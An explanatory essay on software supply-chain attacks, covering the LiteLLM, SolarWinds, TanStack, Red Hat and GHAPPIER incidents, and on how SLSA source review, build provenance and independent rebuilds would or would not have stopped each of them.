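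On 27 May, somebody at the company published a settings file that contained the platform's master key. Staff soon noticed, removed the file from the public history and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and copy the owner's token. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before certain sensitive actions, but this check didn't apply to that type of token.

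The attacker then ran automated jobs in the company's repositories that collected the secrets the jobs could access. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) dates such jobs to 11 days before the malicious release, the day the attacker stole the owner's token. The stolen secrets included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights and credentials for other internal systems. The attacker could now propose changes as one employee and approve them as another.

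The attacker tried to alter the repository that controls releases so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious source. Wang reports that approvals on this repository were heavily restricted and that the attacker couldn't get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and pushed the change through.

The release itself still needed two steps. Normally an authorised engineer started it, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approved it. A remote attacker could not easily have met the device requirement. But the company had relaxed it that same week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

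LiteLLM's staff were under unusual pressure at the time. They had finished fixing a critical vulnerability on 6 October, and they gave the fix privately to business customers for three weeks before making it public. During those weeks they had to build, test and publish every release twice (LiteLLM, 2026). They were also issuing many more backports, which are fixes for older versions, and the release engineers had time for little else. The company doesn't say that the private fix led it to relax the rule, but the workload helps explain why it didn't want every release to wait for one device.

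Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the device requirement anyway. The company believes the attacker started the release with one token and approved it with another to attract less attention in the audit logs. If so, the attack didn't depend on the relaxed rule, though the rule made it harder to notice.

### Exposure and aftermath

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, or 4:40 a.m. in California. The company learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the employees with access to that registry had to be woken. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the "latest" label also pointed to an infected image, so some users received the malware without asking for that version.

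The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of the package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims is probably smaller, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The malware collected passwords and keys, and the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service within about four and a half hours of the release. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

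On the day of the attack, LiteLLM stated that the attacker had needed to compromise "multiple independent security controls". It later warned that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, and this one looks doubtful because the master key alone was enough to get the owner's token, which gave access to the engineers' tokens and the settings.

An audit report had not revealed the weakness either, or at least had not led anyone to fix it. LiteLLM had announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, six weeks before the attack. Such reports assess how a company's safeguards worked over a past period, so this one could not have covered a rule LiteLLM relaxed in October. The leaked master key had already been valid for more than three months.

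LiteLLM responded by locking its public registries and removing everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure the attacker had not touched. It also began revoking all its tokens. It replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched to keyless signing on 15 November. It opened a permanent private registry for urgent fixes, and the security company Trail of Bits examined its code. LiteLLM also moved regular releases from Saturdays to Tuesday mornings, when more staff are presumably at work, though its announcement, *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026), doesn't mention the attack.

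Keyless signing would probably not have stopped this attack, because the attacker controlled what the official pipeline built, and the pipeline would have obtained a genuine certificate for the result.

### Why the owner's token mattered more than the approvals

A rule is only as strong as the weakest credential that can suspend it. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of stealing any one engineer's token and a 1% chance of stealing the owner's, and that these chances are independent. The attacker can get a change accepted with two engineers' tokens or with the owner's alone. The chance of success is

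1 − (1 − 0.02²) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.04%

Requiring a third engineer would reduce this to about 1.00%, while taking away the owner's power to suspend the rule instead would reduce it to 0.04%. A third approval would add work but almost no protection, because nearly all the risk comes from the owner's token. At LiteLLM the chances weren't independent, since the owner's token led to the others.

Exceptions often exist for good reasons. A team may need to publish a security fix while the second approver is asleep, or repair a faulty test that blocks every merge. Removing the override could leave users exposed to a known vulnerability for longer. But urgent exceptions can become routine, as the emergency procedure did at Bashi AI.

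People create such credentials for convenience, without deciding to weaken a rule. LiteLLM's agent platform only needed to open pull requests, and the owner's token was an easy way to allow that. Nobody intended the platform to control releases. A company listing who can override its approval rules therefore has to count every program that holds an administrator's token, including half-forgotten experiments.

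### Protecting the settings from whoever holds a token

The easiest improvement is to keep administrators' tokens away from agents and automated jobs. If the LiteLLM platform had used its own account, with permission only to propose changes to a few projects, the stolen token would not have let the attacker disable any rules. Administrators who keep a separate account for the settings should log in to it rarely, with a hardware key, and never leave a token for it on a computer or server.

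A company can also require two people to change the settings. One way is to store the rules in a file that has its own two-party review and have a small program apply approved versions to the platform. This works only if nobody can edit the settings directly and the program's credential is well protected, because anyone who stole it would have an owner's powers. SLSA recommends something similar for the unusual case where an organisation removes content from its history for legal or privacy reasons. An administrator and at least one other trusted person should have to start the removal. SLSA sets no such requirement for an administrator who changes the security rules, although that can do just as much harm.

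Alerts can help when one person can still disable the restrictions on a release repository. This happens rarely enough that every maintainer could get a message each time. The message has to go through a channel that can't be silenced with the owner's token, and somebody has to be awake to read it. The attack on LiteLLM took place before dawn, and the company learned of the malicious release more than an hour after it appeared.

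A delay gives people time to respond to the alert. If a change that weakens a rule took effect only after 24 hours, staff could cancel it the next morning. A delay without an alert would do little, because the LiteLLM attacker had access for 11 days and could have waited. The delay should apply only to changes that weaken protection. Anyone on duty should be able to stop a release or tighten a rule at once. LiteLLM's infected Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer than the PyPI package because too few people could remove them.

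Urgent fixes need a faster route. An exception could apply to one named release, expire within hours and require a review the next day. LiteLLM could also have registered a second approval device for another employee, which would have sped up releases without letting an attacker approve one remotely. The second device would not have protected the company against misuse of the owner's token.

Customers can use control continuity by having their software accept only Level 4 revisions. The software would then reject any revision that joined a branch while two-party review was off, provided the platform issued accurate attestations and the attacker couldn't disable the check. SLSA is also considering whether summaries should state how long each rule has been in force. A customer could then distinguish a rule that had been in force for two years from one restored that morning.

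Even with these measures, someone still needs the final authority to recover the organisation if an administrator dies or loses a key. The hosting platform's staff may also have the power to intervene. A company can keep its recovery credential offline, for example on a hardware key in a safe that two people must open together. This is slow, which is acceptable because the company should need the credential only about once in several years.

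A more general defence against stolen tokens, under consideration for SLSA, is to forbid bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. The GitHub tokens stolen from LiteLLM were bearer tokens. A replacement could require each request to carry proof of a private key that stays on one device, so a copied token would be useless elsewhere. An agent running on that device could still use the token.

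## From the approved source to the software that ships

Users run a package that a build pipeline made from the approved source code, and no reviewer has seen the finished files. Anyone who can interfere with the pipeline can add code without proposing a change or getting an approval, even if two honest people review each change and nobody can suspend the approval rule.

### Malicious code inserted during the build at SolarWinds

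SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) revealed that official Orion updates contained a backdoor. The affected file had SolarWinds' genuine signature, dated 24 March 2020.

The intruders had not changed SolarWinds' source code repository, according to the company's later account of its investigation (SolarWinds). They had broken into the automated system that built Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program they left on a build server, which worked as follows:

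1. It checked every second whether the server was building Orion.
2. When a build began, it replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor.
3. The server's ordinary tools compiled that file along with the rest of Orion.
4. When the build finished, the program put the original file back.

Microsoft concluded that the intruders probably inserted the backdoor before the final stages of the build, which include signing. SolarWinds therefore signed the backdoor, and the intruders didn't need to steal the company's key. A developer who inspected the repository at any point would have found only the company's own code.

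The intruders took care not to break the build, because a failed build would have made an engineer investigate. Their program checked the hash of the original file before replacing it, to make sure the malicious version would fit. The inserted code also switched off compiler warnings about itself.

The intruders had rehearsed in October 2019 by inserting harmless code, and by then they had been inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months. They removed their tools in June 2020, but the company did not learn of the attack until 12 December. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* mentions two earlier customer support cases that may have been related, both of which the company had investigated without finding the backdoor. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them.

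### How a build system produces provenance

SolarWinds' signature correctly identified the company that released the update, but it contained no information about which source code went into the file or which machine built it. Build provenance is meant to supply this. In SLSA's model, a build platform produces it in the following steps:

1. A person or an event, such as a merge, starts a build and sets its parameters. These include the source repository, the branch and the file of build instructions.
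2. The platform's control plane, the part that projects using the platform can't alter, prepares a build environment and fetches the source.
3. The project's own instructions run in that environment. They download components, compile and test the code, and assemble the package.
4. The control plane records the package's hash, the parameters and the platform's identity, and signs the record.
5. The project or the package registry publishes the signed record alongside the package.

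Suppose that B(P) is the package that an undisturbed build would produce from parameters P, which here include the exact source revision. Honest provenance links P to B(P). An attacker who wants users to accept a malicious package Y can try to obtain either of two records:

tampered build: (P, Y), where Y ≠ B(P)

malicious source: (P′, Y), where Y = B(P′)

In a tampered build, the record identifies the approved source, but that source alone would not have produced the package. This happened at SolarWinds, although the record there was only a signature. When the source itself is malicious, the provenance is entirely accurate, and a user can find the problem only by checking whether P′ is a revision the project properly accepted.

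### SLSA's Build levels

The three levels of SLSA's Build track differ mainly in how hard the record is to falsify. As in the Source track, each level includes the requirements of the one below.

| Build level | What it requires | What it prevents | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned. | Mistakes, such as building a release from the wrong commit | Forge the provenance |
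| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance. | Changes to the package or its provenance after the build | Interfere with the build while it runs |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the project's build instructions. | Interference from other builds, and theft of the signing secrets | Get malicious code into the source, or take over the platform |

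Level 2 is enough against an attacker who only replaces finished files, as at OVHcloud. Level 3 is necessary when the attacker can run code on the build platform. SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases but warns that existing platforms usually need significant changes to reach it.

SLSA lists SolarWinds among the attacks that its higher Build levels would have made more difficult. This is only partly true, because Level 3 does not cover a compromise of the build platform itself, and the intruders controlled a program on SolarWinds' build server. If that server had also produced the provenance, it would probably have recorded the official repository and the correct revision, along with the hash of a backdoored package.

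### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each, according to the security company Rapid7, and all 84 had valid provenance. The most popular of the affected packages has more than 12 million downloads a week.

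Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy compromise. Earlier worms in the Shai-Hulud family had started with stolen credentials. This time the attackers began with a pull request, which anyone can open. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises the project's own account, describes a chain of three weaknesses:

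1. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the project's own privileges, before any maintainer had accepted the code.
2. The attackers' code placed altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that other jobs reused. The release job was one of them.
3. About eight hours later, a maintainer made a legitimate change to the main branch, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered files, and the malicious code in them copied the job's identity token from memory.

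npm accepted the token as permission to publish TanStack's packages, and Sigstore accepted it as proof of identity when issuing a certificate for the provenance. The release job's tests failed, so the job skipped its normal publishing step, but the malicious code sent the packages to npm directly.

No maintainer approved the malicious code, and the attackers never needed to merge it. They also falsely listed the commit's author as Claude, Anthropic's AI model, using the name and email address that appear on many genuine commits. Git accepts any author name, so this required no access to Anthropic's systems.

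The malware stole credentials and used them to infect other projects. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including packages from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. For up to 24 hours, the malware repeatedly tested the stolen GitHub token and deleted the user's files if it had been revoked. Victims therefore had to remove the malware before revoking the token.

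Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies affected and received a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the intruders reached only the company's GitHub environment and not its customers' production systems.

### Did the packages meet Build Level 3?

StepSecurity, which discovered the attack, called the TanStack versions the first documented case of an npm worm producing packages with valid provenance. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) and Unit 42 both described that provenance as "SLSA Build Level 3". In a later analysis, SLSA agreed that the signatures were valid but put npm's built-in provenance at Level 2.

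SLSA bases its argument on three rules for Level 3 platforms, all of which the TanStack attack violated. One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses. A build must not have access to the platform's secrets, including those used to sign provenance, and it must not be able to influence the environment of a later build.

If the packages did meet Level 3, the attack showed that software can satisfy the highest level of the Build track and still come from a build that an outsider had tampered with. Companies that had adopted Level 3 would then need another safeguard, such as monitoring what a package does during installation, which Unit 42 considers essential. If SLSA is right that the packages fell short of Level 3, the attack exploited a known gap between Levels 2 and 3, which projects could close by moving to a platform that isolates its builds.

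SLSA has an obvious interest in defending its framework, but its reading fits the text of the specification better. The specification advises users to keep their own list of build platforms, with the highest level at which they trust each one, rather than rely on the provenance for the level. They may trust a platform only to Level 2 even if it claims Level 3. TanStack's provenance, which Kurmi reproduces, lists the repository, the main branch, the release instructions and GitHub's hosted build machines, but somebody still has to decide whether those machines are properly isolated.

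The mistake is understandable, because GitHub's platform can reach Level 3, but only when a project runs its build through shared instructions that its own developers don't write. According to SLSA, this narrows the opportunities for attack but transfers trust to whoever controls those instructions. A company that asks its suppliers for "SLSA provenance" could receive either kind, so it should ask which platform and configuration produced it.

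Level 3 would not have fixed everything at TanStack either, because the job that ran strangers' code is outside SLSA's scope, and an attacker could have used it to steal other credentials. StepSecurity and SLSA agree that provenance identifies the pipeline that built a package but doesn't show that the pipeline was free of malicious code.

### What might have stopped the TanStack release

Requiring proof of source review would not have stopped this attack. The provenance listed a revision on TanStack's main branch that the attackers had not altered, so any review of it would have been genuine. Checking for the expected repository and builder would not have helped either, since both were correct.

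TanStack's npm publishing setup trusted the whole repository instead of one set of release instructions on a protected branch. Unit 42 blames this weakness, but fixing it would probably not have prevented the attack, because the stolen token came from the correct release job on the main branch.

Other evidence was available within minutes. Both jobs that published malicious packages had failed, and SLSA points out that an alert for packages published during a failed job would have caught them. When Kurmi compared two versions of one package, the malicious one had 23 more files and was 3.7 times as large when unpacked. One of the new files was in a place that the project's settings excluded from publication.

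TanStack acknowledged it had been careless, since GitHub had warned for years about the type of job that let the attackers in. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, the project removed that type of job, switched off its caches and planned to assign code owners to the folder that holds its build instructions.

GitHub has since changed its defaults. Jobs that handle untrusted contributions can no longer alter the cache that other jobs use, and GitHub's standard tool for fetching code no longer fetches outsiders' code in the riskiest situations unless a project opts out. These changes block the route the attackers took. In its announcement, GitHub doesn't mention any change that would stop malicious code already running in a job from getting that job's identity token.

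npm also introduced an optional feature called staged publishing, which reintroduces a human approval at the very end. The pipeline uploads a package, but npm doesn't release it until a maintainer approves it and confirms with a second factor. The TanStack attackers had no maintainer's second factor, so their 84 packages would have waited. A maintainer who had just seen her release job fail would have had good reason to be suspicious. On an ordinary day, however, she would be approving built files that are hard to read, and she might soon come to approve them out of habit.

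### Accurate provenance for unreviewed code at Red Hat

On 1 June 2026, three weeks after the TanStack attack, somebody published malicious versions of at least 32 of the software company Red Hat's packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) explains that the packages are components of the website where customers manage its cloud services. Red Hat did not release a new version of the website while the malicious packages were available.

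The attacker had taken over an employee's GitHub account. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* cites the security company Wiz, which found that the account uploaded "orphan" commits to two repositories. Orphan commits have no connection to a project's earlier history. These commits did not go through a pull request, so nobody reviewed them. The attacker then started the projects' own build jobs, which built and published the malicious code with valid provenance.

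At TanStack, malicious code interfered with a build of legitimate source. At Red Hat, the build worked as intended, and the provenance correctly described where the packages came from. Level 3 would have made no difference there, because isolating a build doesn't change the code that goes into it.

A rule requiring proof of source review would have stopped the Red Hat packages if npm or the users had enforced it. No second person approved the orphan commits, so GitHub could not truthfully have attested that they met Source Level 4. A much simpler rule that SLSA suggests, accepting only revisions in the history of an expected branch, would probably have been enough, because orphan commits are by definition outside that history. Limiting npm's trust to release jobs on the main branch, as Unit 42 recommends, would probably have blocked the packages too.

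### GHAPPIER and direct access to the main branch

The simpler rule would have failed in September 2026, when an attacker put malicious code on the main branch itself. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The affected package, dforge-mcp, is a server that AI tools can connect to. CloudSEK calls the malicious program hidden in it GHAPPIER.

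On 9 September an attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. CloudSEK doesn't know how the attacker got access but suspects that malware had infected a developer's computer. The account could upload code straight to the main branch. The attacker changed three lines of the release instructions so that any upload to that branch would start a release. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker changed the instructions again so that the release needed no human involvement.

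The first malicious version was faulty and could not be installed. The next one worked and remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes. Its malicious code ran only when a user started the server, so installation alone did no harm. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had broken into any organisation. It also found no flaw in GitHub or npm, and described everything the attacker did as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key".

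The provenance named the attacker's own commit, which was by then part of the main branch. The package would also have passed npm's command for checking signatures. A rule requiring proof of two-party review would have stopped the release, because that proof would have been missing. But a project with one maintainer can't provide such proof for its legitimate releases either. Its users would have to give up the package, make an exception or find someone else to review it.

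CloudSEK's main lesson is that anyone who could upload code to this repository could also publish the package, because npm accepted whatever the repository's pipeline produced. The same applies to a coding agent using a developer's account. A company might let the agent upload to the main branch to save time, without realising that this also lets it release software to customers. CloudSEK recommends an alert when someone changes the conditions that start a release. Requiring a named person to approve changes to the release instructions would be a stronger safeguard.

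A reviewed-source rule also has the weaknesses of the review it relies on. In attacks like those on LiteLLM and XZ Utils, an attestation of two-party review could have correctly identified the accounts involved even though the code was malicious.

### What users have to check

Provenance protects nobody unless somebody checks it, and confirming that the signature is valid is only the start. Suppose that a customer's computer is about to install the update with the 300-line change. Following SLSA's guidance, its software would do the following:

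1. Verify the signature on the provenance and confirm that it came from a build platform the customer trusts.
2. Calculate the package's hash and compare it with the hash in the provenance.
3. Look up the highest Build level at which the customer trusts that platform.
4. Compare the repository, the build instructions and the other parameters with the values expected for this package, and reject any parameter it doesn't recognise.
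5. Fetch the source attestation for the revision and confirm that it meets the required Source level.

A customer who stopped after the first step would accept a package that an attacker built from a different repository on the same platform. The second step prevents someone from attaching genuine provenance to a different file. The fourth catches unofficial copies of the project, and the fifth would have caught the Red Hat and GHAPPIER releases. None of the steps would reliably have caught TanStack's packages unless the customer required Level 3 and correctly recorded that the platform didn't meet it.

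The customer also needs to know which values to expect. The software company can publish the correct values, or the customer's software can record those of the first version it installs and warn if they later change. The second method is easy and would have flagged the malicious Mastra versions, which lacked provenance. But it gives no protection if the first version is malicious, and it produces false alarms when a project legitimately moves to a new repository. The list of expected values also needs protection, because an attacker who can edit it can make any package pass the check. SLSA suggests two-party review for changes to the list.

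SLSA recommends that package registries make these checks before they accept an upload, since this protects every user at once. If npm had required reviewed source for dforge-mcp, nobody could have installed the malicious version. Users who want protection against a compromised registry still have to check for themselves.

SLSA rates each package separately, so a package at Build Level 3 can include components that have no provenance. None of the five steps would examine the outside component that the 300-line change adds. A thorough customer would check each component and then the tools that built it, but SLSA says that some exceptions are almost always necessary and that few organisations can do all this work themselves. It proposes that a trusted organisation check the evidence and sign a short summary, which customers verify instead. This makes checking practical, but customers then depend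 on that organisation's judgement.

### Rebuilding the software independently

Another way to detect a tampered build is to repeat it elsewhere. A build is reproducible if the same inputs always give the same output, bit for bit. Someone who doesn't trust the published package can then build the named revision on a separate system and compare the hashes. If the hashes differ, at least one of the builds went wrong or was tampered with.

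Comparing the release with an independent build would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. A clean build from the company's repository would not have contained it, since the malicious source file existed only on the compromised server during the build. The comparison would also have exposed the TanStack packages, with their 23 additional files. But an independent build of the Red Hat or GHAPPIER code would have reproduced the malware exactly, and the matching hashes might have given users false confidence.

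| Case | Where the malicious code entered | Would proof of two-party review have stopped it? | Would an independent rebuild have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | During the build | No | Yes, if the build was reproducible |
| TanStack | During the build | No | Yes, if the build was reproducible |
| Red Hat | In an unreviewed commit outside the main branch | Yes | No |
| GHAPPIER | In an unreviewed commit on the main branch | Yes | No |

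A company that wants protection against all four therefore needs both safeguards.

Rebuilding works only if an attacker can't compromise all the builders together. Suppose that k builders compare their results, that an attacker has a chance p of compromising each one separately, and that there is a chance c of a shared flaw that compromises them all. The chance that every builder produces the same malicious package is

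c + (1 − c) × p^k

If each of three builders has a 2% chance of being compromised and they share no flaws, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.0008%. A 0.5% chance of a shared flaw raises that to about 0.5%, more than 600 times as high. SLSA's example of a shared flaw is rebuilders that all run the same vulnerable pipeline software. After it was attacked, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments, with different build systems and separate logins, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to break into all three, with different credentials for each.

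Many projects can't use this method immediately. A build may record the current time or a folder name in its output, which makes two untampered builds differ. Engineers have to remove each of these differences before a mismatch can be evidence of tampering. Companies that keep their source code secret must either show it to outside rebuilders or pay for several independent build systems. Rebuilding also doesn't detect a malicious component if every builder downloads the same one.

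Some package systems already depend on independent rebuilding. Users of the Go programming language usually download packages from a central service that assembles them from public source code. Anyone can repeat that work, and a shared database of hashes ensures that every user receives the same file.

Independent builders can also help when a build isn't reproducible, by publishing packages they built from the same source on their own isolated systems. Users can install those instead. SLSA notes that the altered cache at TanStack would not have affected such packages. Users would have to trust the independent builder instead of the original pipeline, and the builder would still have to decide which source revisions to accept.

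Comparing builds takes longer than publishing a package, which took the TanStack attackers only six minutes. The comparison protects only users who wait for the result. Since July 2026, GitHub's update service, Dependabot, has by default waited at least three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. That delay would give rebuilders time to find a mismatch.
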